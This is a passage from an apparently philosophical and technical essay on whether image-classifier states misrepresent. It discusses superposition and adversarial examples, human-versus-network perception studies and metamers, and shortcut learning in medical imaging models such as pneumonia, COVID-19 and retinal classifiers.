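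Researchers seldom find anything as tidy as u and v in a trained network. When Geiger and other colleagues examined one that had learned the comparison task, no sets of units matched B₁ and B₂. They found a match only after rotating the layer's activation space, so that they looked at mixtures of activations instead of single units. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if any mapping is allowed, though the mappings in the proof are too complicated for even multi-layered networks to learn in practice. A claim that a network implements a circuit therefore means little unless the researcher restricts the mapping, usually to linear ones. Simple probes are preferable for a similar reason.

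### Shape and bird information that goes unused

Networks with a texture bias still carry a good deal of information about shape. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam and colleagues (2021) froze such networks and recovered the silhouettes of objects by training a small read-out on the networks' activations. A complete loss of shape information through the layers therefore can't explain these networks' low shape-bias scores.

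In *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used artificial pictures in which they controlled which features predicted the label. Training strengthened the features that the task required but only partly suppressed the others. When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. Because a probe can decode features from an untrained network, which has not learned to use them, decoding shape from a layer is weak evidence that the layer represents shape in Harding's sense.

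The evidence on backgrounds comes from Kirichenko and colleagues (2022). In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, they took networks trained on datasets such as Waterbirds and retrained only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which birds and backgrounds were evenly paired. Worst-group accuracy rose to about the level of the best methods that retrain the whole network.

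In the two-measurement example, the new weights might be 1 for s and 0 for g. The gull in the forest then scores +1 and gets the right label, though neither activation has changed. If s means "waterbird" and g means "water", both activations were already accurate, and the error came from the readout, the weights that turn the last activations into a label. In that case, only the final score misrepresented the bird, and that score is also the state that best fits the category reading.

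Real networks are less clear-cut, because retraining the last layer amounts to training a linear probe and using its output as the label. This shows that the information was there in an easily readable form, but not that any single state represented the bird. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations, and the new weights may combine traces of beaks, feathers and outlines that the old network never put together. The old network would then have had the information needed to represent the bird without representing it, and describing its fault as a bad readout of a good representation would give it too much credit.

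To help distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could change the activations along the direction defined by the new weights while leaving the old weights in place. If the old label changed, the original network was already using that direction, perhaps too weakly; otherwise, it was not using the information. Either way, there could still be faults earlier in the network. In most of the extra errors that Bersch and colleagues found on distant backgrounds, few image patches gave the object's label, so a better readout would probably not have helped.

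### Many features in few dimensions

The two-measurement example gives each feature an activation of its own. Real networks often carry more features than a layer has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature has a direction, and some of the directions have to overlap. If a_i is the strength of feature i in a picture and v_i is its direction, with a length of 1, the layer's activations are

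h = Σ a_i v_i

and a later layer that measures feature j along its direction gets

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The first term is the feature itself. The rest is interference from the other features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with v_j. An ordinary picture contains few of the features, so the interference stays small, and a network can learn thresholds that suppress it.

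An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose 50 features unrelated to cats each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the measurement of "cat", as much as a clear cat would, even though the cat feature itself stays at 0.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that a small network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, but drew only tentative conclusions about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip when features settled into opposite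 pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

Nobody has a method for changing superposition directly in a real image classifier, so in ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But smaller errors would also be expected if adversarial training had simply discarded non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts, because the autoencoders would then have fewer features to rebuild. Altered pictures activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features in the last stage as ordinary pictures did, which is a stronger sign of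 interference.

### Testing the interference account

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task whose right answer they could recalculate after any alteration. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the right class is the one with the most evidence. The networks had to pass this list through fewer dimensions than there were classes. To turn a label from class s to class t most efficiently, an attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

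v_i · (v_t − v_s)

This prediction assumes that the network reads and stores each class along the same direction, which was roughly true in these networks. The attacks that a standard search program found matched the prediction closely, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples because any change that altered the label also altered the right answer.

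The account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained from different starting points arranged their directions differently when the input features were independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks then transferred.

The results for photographs are less decisive. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the labels. An attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on labels other than the original and the target was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each label. The network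 with the two-dimensional layer labelled 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with the ten-dimensional layer.

Some of the high correlation also arises because all ten scores are weighted sums of the same two activations, so pushing those activations towards "car" changes the other labels' scores too. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under the mildest penalty on large weights and 0.79 under the strongest. The strongest penalty left the activations varying in only about six dimensions, so interference seems to matter most in heavily compressed networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that other causes may dominate in other networks.

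### Whether the "cat" state is wrong

If interference activates a "cat" state, the state is active without its usual cause. The altered picture contains slight traces of many unrelated features but no cat, and it may also lack any faint pattern typical of cat photographs. In that case the state is wrong on both the category reading and the feature reading, as it is with adversarial bugs. In the case Ilyas and colleagues describe, by contrast, the alteration adds a pattern that does predict the label. They take a feature's robustness to depend on the pictures and the permitted changes, whereas for Stevinson and colleagues the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction lies relative to the others.

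But the formula for the most efficient attack implies that attacks rarely work through interference alone. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "dog" don't overlap, and an attacker wants to change an image's label from "dog" to "cat". The formula gives a change of +1 for "cat", −1 for "dog", and 0.1 for each unrelated feature that overlaps with "cat" by 0.1. Each change affects the gap between the two scores in proportion to its square. Fifty such unrelated features contribute 0.5 of a total of 2.5, or a fifth. The rest comes from adding real evidence of a cat and removing real evidence of a dog. With 1,000 unrelated features, their share rises to 10 of 12, or five sixths.

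This mixture of real evidence and interference may explain how Ilyas and colleagues' new networks learned to label ordinary pictures from altered ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they did not test this. A network that learned "cat" only from traces of unrelated features would not be expected to recognise real cats, so the alterations must also have contained some real evidence of the label. When an altered picture activates a "cat" state, the state is responding partly to that evidence and partly to interference. Nobody has measured the proportions in an ordinary image classifier, so neither "hidden feature" nor "interference" is yet a safe description of adversarial examples in general.

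### The objection that contents have no fixed place

To ask whether a "cat" state is wrong, we have to assume that a particular unit or direction has its own content. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that we have no good reason to assume this. He accepts that networks represent in a functional sense, since their activations help them perform tasks. But he denies that we are justified in matching units and weights to particular aspects of the world, the way we can match the terms of a simple regression equation to height or weight.

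His main argument for this concerns distributed representation. If every unit helps to represent every content, changing one weight changes what all the units contribute. Adding a single training picture, using a different learning rate or training the network a second time would do the same. The content of any one unit would then depend on accidental details of training, and only the network as a whole could be said to represent anything.

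Intervention experiments answer part of this. The rotated layer in the comparison task shows that a content can be spread over many units and still have specific effects. When Neuhaus and colleagues deleted the contributions of the harmful combinations from a ResNet-50, the network made fewer errors on misleading pictures and its ordinary accuracy barely changed. If every part of the network had contributed equally to every content, this deletion should have done much wider damage.

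Contents may also vary less between training runs than Duede's argument suggests. Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps between label directions in vision transformers trained from different random starting points, and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between runs. This result is for the last layer, where the training labels determine what each direction is for. In their artificial task, the arrangement varied freely when the features were independent, so it may be less stable in the middle layers of some networks. But even if a content is an accident of training, it is still a content and can be misapplied, just as people can misapply the word "cat" although it could have meant something else.

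Duede also complains that the evidence underdetermines interpretations of a network's parts, and interventions do not fully remove that difficulty. If changing a direction turns "hummingbird" into another label, the direction helps to produce the label "hummingbird". But the result would be the same whether the direction means "hummingbird", "bird feeder" or "red object hanging in a garden". Trying the intervention on pictures that contain only one of these would narrow down what activates the direction, but if an empty feeder activates it, the direction could either correctly represent the feeder or misrepresent it as a hummingbird.

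## Comparisons with human observers

Most people shown a photograph of an empty feeder would say that it contains no hummingbird, and asking them seems a simple way to decide whether the label "hummingbird" is wrong. Buckner points out that the definition of an adversarial example already relies on human vision in this way, because people must give the same answer before and after the image is altered.

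People can be wrong about what a photograph shows. If everyone mistakes a stick insect for a twig, a network that labels it "stick insect" is still right, because there was an insect in front of the camera. Human judgment is a more plausible standard for pictures that show no real object, such as the merged cat and elephant. For these pictures, it matters how much people and networks differ, and whether they detect different features or draw different conclusions from the same ones.

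### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict the labels that networks give to adversarial images. They ran eight experiments online, most with 200 participants. Some used "fooling images", which show no object but are confidently labelled as one by a network. AlexNet, for example, labelled a golden blob "bagel". In the first experiment, participants saw 48 fooling images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image, and guessed which one AlexNet had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

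People might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden. The second experiment therefore paired AlexNet's first choice with its second, such as "bagel" with "pretzel", and people still tended to prefer the first. In two further experiments, people chose from all 48 labels and did about equally well whether they were guessing the machine's answer or answering "What is this?" The remaining experiments used pictures resembling television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces.

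Zhou and Firestone mostly reported what percentage of participants did better than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the network.

| Task | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
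| Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static pictures | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ because it takes very little to beat chance. Someone who guesses blindly among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the network once on average, so two matches count as better than chance. The probability of exactly k matches is

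P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)^k · (47/48)^(48−k)

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 48. This gives 37% for one match and 26% for two or more. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match, so by their method about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures.

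Agreement also varied widely between pictures. It was at or below chance for 21 of the 48, while a few pictures, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", looked like the object named. Many of the others had a visible feature that fitted several labels. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using these features to rule out unlikely answers, and tested this with ten of the pictures and four labels for each. When the three alternatives came at random from the other pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives also fitted the visible features, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For example, a picture the network labelled "volcano" contained a fluorescent orange curve, which also fitted "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had been over 99% confident in its labels when choosing from all 1,000.

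Pictures that fooled at least nine out of ten networks gave a similar result. With well-matched alternatives, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance, though they agreed with one another more than with the networks. For a new set of static-like pictures, people agreed with the networks at chance level even without specially chosen alternatives.

These results suggest that people can see some of the features that drive a network's label, but that an orange curve only narrows down the possibilities for a person, while it is enough for the network to label an image "volcano". This somewhat supports the feature reading, because the strange part is the step from the curve to the label.

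Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they thought the limits of human eyesight might explain this, rather than how people recognise objects. Some alterations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity can't be the main explanation, because the same method produced some pictures that people could decipher and others that they couldn't. Networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes in ways people can easily see.

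### Faint changes that sway people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether faint alterations affect people without their noticing. They made the networks' first stage of processing more like that of human vision, and used alterations that fooled many different networks. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, and were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if the alteration pushed networks towards "dog". According to Dujmović and colleagues, human accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks mislabelled the same pictures with high confidence.

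A small loss of accuracy may only reflect damage to the picture from the alteration. To check for this, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, first compared each alteration with the same alteration turned upside down, which is just as large but has little effect on networks. They changed pixel values by up to 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The 38 participants' error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright version. Even with unlimited viewing time, people made a few more errors with the upright version, so it may have hidden details they needed.

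Three larger experiments, each with about 390 people, avoided this problem by showing two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, the first copy might push networks towards "cat" and the second towards "truck", though the photograph showed neither. Participants had to choose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Because both copies were altered, damage to the picture could not by itself favour either one. The alterations were also smaller, between 2 and 16 steps. People's choices leaned in the same direction as the networks' by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, and the bias grew with the size of the alteration.

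The participants had to pick one copy, and nothing suggests that they saw a cat. But a consistent bias in the predicted direction is hard to explain unless human vision picks up some of the same patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues call the object in the photograph the predominant signal and the alteration the subordinate signal, and they accept that networks give the subordinate signal far more weight than people do. In the earlier example of a network with one measurement for the bird and another for the background, people would be like a version that gives one measurement very little weight. If so, calling these patterns invisible is slightly misleading, because people have some sensitivity to them even though they don't notice them.

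### Pictures that only a network treats as the same

An adversarial example looks the same as the original image to people, but a network responds to the two differently. Researchers can also make pictures that produce the same response in a network but look completely different to people. Two stimuli are metamers for a system if they differ physically but the system responds to them in the same way, as when two different mixtures of light look like the same colour.

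Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for individual layers of a network. They recorded the layer's activations h(x) for a natural photograph x, started with random noise x′, and adjusted the noise to make

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

as small as possible. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt their training pictures in much the same way. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of two unrelated pictures would, and if the network gave both the same label.

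About 20 people in each experiment then sorted metamers and natural photographs into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. Those from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance, about 6%. This happened with all ten ordinary vision networks in the first two experiments, and with networks that had learned without labels. Training on Stylized-ImageNet didn't help, so texture bias can't be the whole explanation. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from the late layers were still much harder than photographs.

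The method reveals which differences between images a network discards. If two images produce exactly the same activations in one layer, and later layers receive no other input, no later layer can distinguish them, though earlier layers may still respond to them differently. A network could therefore distinguish a cat from a patch of noise in its early layers and then discard the differences that a person relies on to recognize the cat.

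Other networks also usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late-layer metamers. Feather and colleagues infer that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, and that recognising objects doesn't require ignoring it. They consider whether each person also has private metamers that nobody else would recognise. Researchers can't test this in the same way, because they can't measure a person's neural activity in enough detail to make a picture that matches it. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses people's perceptual feedback, which may offer an indirect test. For now, the best evidence that private metamers are avoidable is that changes to a network's training or design made its metamers much more recognisable.

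Metamers are a problem for both the category reading and the feature reading. Suppose a noisy metamer activates a late state as strongly as the original photograph of a cat did. If the state means "cat", as the category reading holds, it misrepresents the noise. On the feature reading, it also misrepresents the noise if it means "cat fur" and the noise contains no fur. If it instead means whatever the two images share, it may be accurate, but the disjunction problem returns if that content can only be described as "anything that produces these activations". A defender of either reading could reply that such noise never appears in ordinary photographs, so training never required the network to distinguish it from a cat.

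### Texture in the human visual cortex

People nearly always chose the shape in Geirhos and colleagues' conflict pictures, but the parts of the brain that recognise objects may not represent shape. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, studied regions of the visual cortex that respond selectively to particular categories of object. People easily notice when an object's features are in the wrong places, so if these regions are responsible for object perception, they should distinguish a natural image from an artificial one with similar features in a scrambled arrangement. Jagadeesh and Gardner report evidence that the regions do not, and describe the representation as texture-like.

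The brain must still use the arrangement of features somewhere, since people notice when it changes. Jagadeesh (2022), in *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, suggests that the visual cortex extracts a large set of complex features, which the brain then selects and combines depending on attention and the task. If so, people could judge objects by shape even though one stage of visual processing represents them much like textures.

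More recent work suggests that networks and brains may share texture-like representations. Activations in image classifiers predict activity in the visual system well, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that both recognise objects in the same way. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the match to the texture-like representations instead, and notes that networks that recognise objects better do not reliably predict neural responses better.

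Some parts of the visual system seem more responsive to texture than others, however. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes an experiment that used neurons' responses to guide two image generators, one that tended to produce textures and one that tended to produce whole objects. The balance shifted gradually towards the object generator from earlier to later brain areas involved in recognising objects. The generators also differed in design and training, so the experiment can't show exactly which property of the pictures mattered.

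If Jagadeesh and Gardner are right, a texture-like state inside a network is not in itself a sign of error. A person could have a similar state and still correctly judge that the merged picture shows a cat's shape. The person and ResNet-50 would then differ partly in how later processing uses the features. This fits the earlier suggestion that different stages may need different interpretations.

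### What a picture looks like and what it looks like it is

Zhou and Firestone suggest reconciling human and machine answers by distinguishing between what something looks like and what it looks like it *is*. The cloud mentioned earlier, for example, looks like a dog without looking like it *is* one. People can make this distinction, but an ordinary classifier can only return the label that fits best, which for a golden blob may well be "bagel". The participants who had to choose a label were in the same position, so choosing "bagel" doesn't mean they thought they were looking at one.

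Buckner (2021) develops this idea in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, arguing that networks may be judging similarity correctly without being able to distinguish a superficial resemblance from membership of a category. Young children and adult chimpanzees also find this distinction difficult, and nobody had trained the networks to make it.

A network's high confidence doesn't rule this out. Softmax exaggerates differences between the scores it converts to probabilities. With only two labels, the higher one gets

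1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is its lead over the other. A lead of 5 gives 99.3%, so a high percentage need not mean that the picture looks very much like the object. Zhou and Firestone point out that the same calculation could make people's votes look equally confident.

The distinction works well for the merged cat. It is less convincing for the picture labelled "volcano", because people who were asked only about resemblance might still have chosen "table lamp". It doesn't help with most late-layer metamers, which look like nothing in particular, or with a cow on a beach, which looks like a cow and is one.

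An appeal to resemblance also leaves open whose standard applies. If a state means "looks like a bagel to people", it is wrong whenever people see no resemblance. If it means "looks like a bagel to this network", it is accurate for almost anything that activates it. A useful content would have to fall between these two, perhaps a specific resemblance in colour or curvature that researchers could measure without relying on the judgements of people or the outputs of the network.

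### Fair comparisons

More broadly, Buckner complains that researchers often compare machines with an idealised picture of human performance, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Researchers with this bias assume that an ability must take its human form, and they overestimate how well people exercise it. In studies of animals, for example, researchers have tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, and treated the results as comparable. Letting a person answer "that's just noise" while forcing a network to choose an object would be a similar mistake.

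The same bias can affect how researchers count training examples. A child who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and may replay the experience in memory and during sleep. Buckner suggests counting this as tens of thousands of examples instead of one. A network that needs many pictures of an object may therefore be more like a child than it seems.

Buckner's warning is sound, but part of his case for the networks is weaker than he suggests. He writes that people can predict networks' labels for meaningless pictures with high accuracy. However, the results with well-matched alternatives show that this accuracy depends heavily on the choices offered. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes the argument by Bowers and colleagues (2023) that there is remarkably little evidence that networks recognise objects as people do. They call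 for severe tests, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Asking people to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" is not a severe test of whether they and the networks see the same thing, and it would be better to offer several round, golden objects as alternatives to "bagel".

A difference between people and networks under fair conditions is good evidence that they use different strategies. Showing that the network is wrong also requires a standard independent of the comparison, such as a record of which animal was in front of the camera. Agreement with people isn't enough to show that a network is right. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, the same faint alterations pushed both people and networks towards "cat" for photographs that contained no cat.

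## Observations of medical imaging systems

The correct label for a medical image can often be established independently of the image, unlike the label for the merged cat and elephant. A laboratory test can show that a patient has COVID-19 whatever the chest X-ray looks like, and a hospital file records the patient's sex. Some medical labels are less independent. In a widely used collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), software extracted the labels from reports that radiologists wrote after looking at the same X-rays.

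Most researchers in this field study networks trained on images that hospitals had already collected. Unlike the researchers who built Waterbirds, they did not choose how often each cue appeared with each diagnosis, so they have to work out afterwards which cues a network used.

Their usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half. A perfect network has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

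### Hospital identity and pneumonia

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

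A program that ignored the lungs could have done nearly as well at the first two hospitals. In the test set, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without it. If a program ranks images only by the hospital they came from, its AUC is the chance that the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, plus half the chance that both came from the same place:

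0.92 × 0.80 + ½ (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for such a program. They also trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heatmaps showed that the network responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because in a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

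This shows that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the researchers selected sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia overall, and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the trained network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network learned to use information about the hospital when the hospital predicted the label.

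The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in the original test is easy to misread as a loss of skill in Indiana. When the researchers tested the same network on each training hospital separately, so that the hospital's identity could not help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, and the 0.931 was high mainly because many comparisons were between hospitals. (The Indiana figure is also uncertain, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.)

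Even the scores within one hospital may not reflect lung disease alone. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

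### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air around the lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the 112,120 NIH images. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain.

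The researchers then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. The network did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

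An untreated patient has the condition but not the drain that usually serves as the cue, like a cow photographed on a beach instead of in a meadow. A patient whose lung has recovered but whose drain is still in place would be like an empty meadow, where the cue is present without the object.

The gap in AUC does not prove that the drain caused the difference. The researchers did not remove drains from any images, and collapsed lungs without drains may be harder to see for other reasons. In the same paper, a network for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and nothing suggests that a misleading object caused that gap.

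A further test gives some support to the drain explanation. The researchers grouped the collapsed-lung images by the network's last activations before the output, using a standard program which had no information about which patients had drains. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group where the network made many errors, and in 84% of those in a group where it made few. The activations therefore differed greatly depending on whether a drain, or something that usually accompanies one, was present.

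### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out how they detected the disease. Their first training set combined 408 images of patients with COVID-19, taken from scientific papers and websites, with the NIH images of patients without it. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

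*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that a network trained on one collection of images had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region but from different hospitals and periods, had an AUC of 0.995 on images from its own collection and 0.70 on the first collection.

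The researchers first looked for the cues with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. The researchers then trained a pair of networks to make images of patients without COVID-19 look like images of patients with it, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, but often the markers and borders too.

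Swapping the markers between a healthy patient's image and an infected patient's image raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient from about one in a million to about even. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the odds more. The swap had a smaller effect on the infected patient's image, leaving odds of about 79 to 1 that the patient had COVID-19. Similar swaps across a random sample of images confirmed that the network used the markers.

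The researchers removed the markers by cropping away the outer part of each image, but the retrained network did no better on the other collection. DeGrave suggests that the images contained many redundant shortcuts, so a network could use others when one was missing. Better data helped more. A network trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and the same period scored 0.80 on the outside collection, compared with 0.70 before, even though it was trained on about a twentieth as many images.

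A test at a new hospital can't reveal every shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. Networks of the same design could identify a patient's sex from the X-ray with an AUC above 0.94 in both collections. In both, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, so a network could use sex to raise its score. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. This inference is reasonable, because the networks lost half their advantage over guessing when tested elsewhere and some shortcuts still worked there, but the researchers did not measure the share directly.

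A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a network learned features specific to one hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. Swapping the markers gives better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in AUC does, because it changes the suspected cue without changing the patient's lungs.

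### Diet from knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The networks had some success, but accounts differ on how much. Dartmouth Health, which led the study, describes the results as highly accurate, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the accuracy for refried beans moderate. Hill and colleagues write that such predictions can be surprisingly accurate and still "lack all face validity".

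According to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays relied on differences in equipment and clinical sites. Removing these cues helped only slightly, because the networks used others instead. Healthcare in Europe quotes one of the researchers as saying the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

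If eating habits differ between clinics and a network can recognise which clinic took a knee X-ray, the image can contain information about diet even if the bones contain none. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 60% of patients at one clinic avoid refried beans, compared with 40% at the other. A program that recognised only the clinic would predict which patients avoid refried beans with an AUC of 0.60.

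This result is too absurd for anyone to take as a discovery about knees. But if the network had predicted something plausible with the same accuracy, such as whether a patient will develop heart disease, many readers might have believed it had found a new sign of illness.

### Sex and race in medical images

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate sets of 12,026 and 999 patients. Eye doctors had not known that they could tell a patient's sex from such photographs.

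Both test sets came from the same two sources as the training images, so the program was not tested at new hospitals. Even so, differences between clinics are unlikely to explain its AUC of 0.97. If half the images came from clinics where 30% of patients were men, and half from clinics where 50% were, a program that recognised only the type of clinic would have an AUC of about 0.60. To reach 0.97 that way, nearly every clinic would have to treat almost only men or almost only women. One of the two sources also used the same model of camera for every patient.

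The cue these networks use is still largely unknown. Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps for 100 photographs and asked three ophthalmologists what the maps highlighted. The maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. But half of these maps also highlighted nonspecific features, and the researchers made the maps with smaller networks than those behind the accuracy figures. The maps therefore may not show what the more accurate networks used.

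DeGrave describes a follow-up study that measured visible features of the retina and used them to predict sex with a simple statistical model. A few features helped, but they explained only part of the networks' success, and it is unclear whether the networks use them. The rest of that success could come from features that doctors could learn to see, or from patterns as faint as those in adversarial examples.

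Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reading Race* that networks can recognise a patient's racial identity in medical images. DeGrave notes that this works for several kinds of scan, that no physician is known to have done it, and that tests of possible confounders found no clear explanation. Poplin and colleagues' networks also predicted ethnicity from images of the retina, with agreement of 0.60 and 0.75 in the two test sets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

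The argument about clinics is weaker for race than for sex, because different clinics often serve different communities. Failing to find a confounder also doesn't show that the cue is anatomical. The ground truth differs too, because recorded race comes from people classifying themselves or one another. A correct prediction matches that classification and need not correspond to any single physical trait.

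### Shortcuts in pre-trained models

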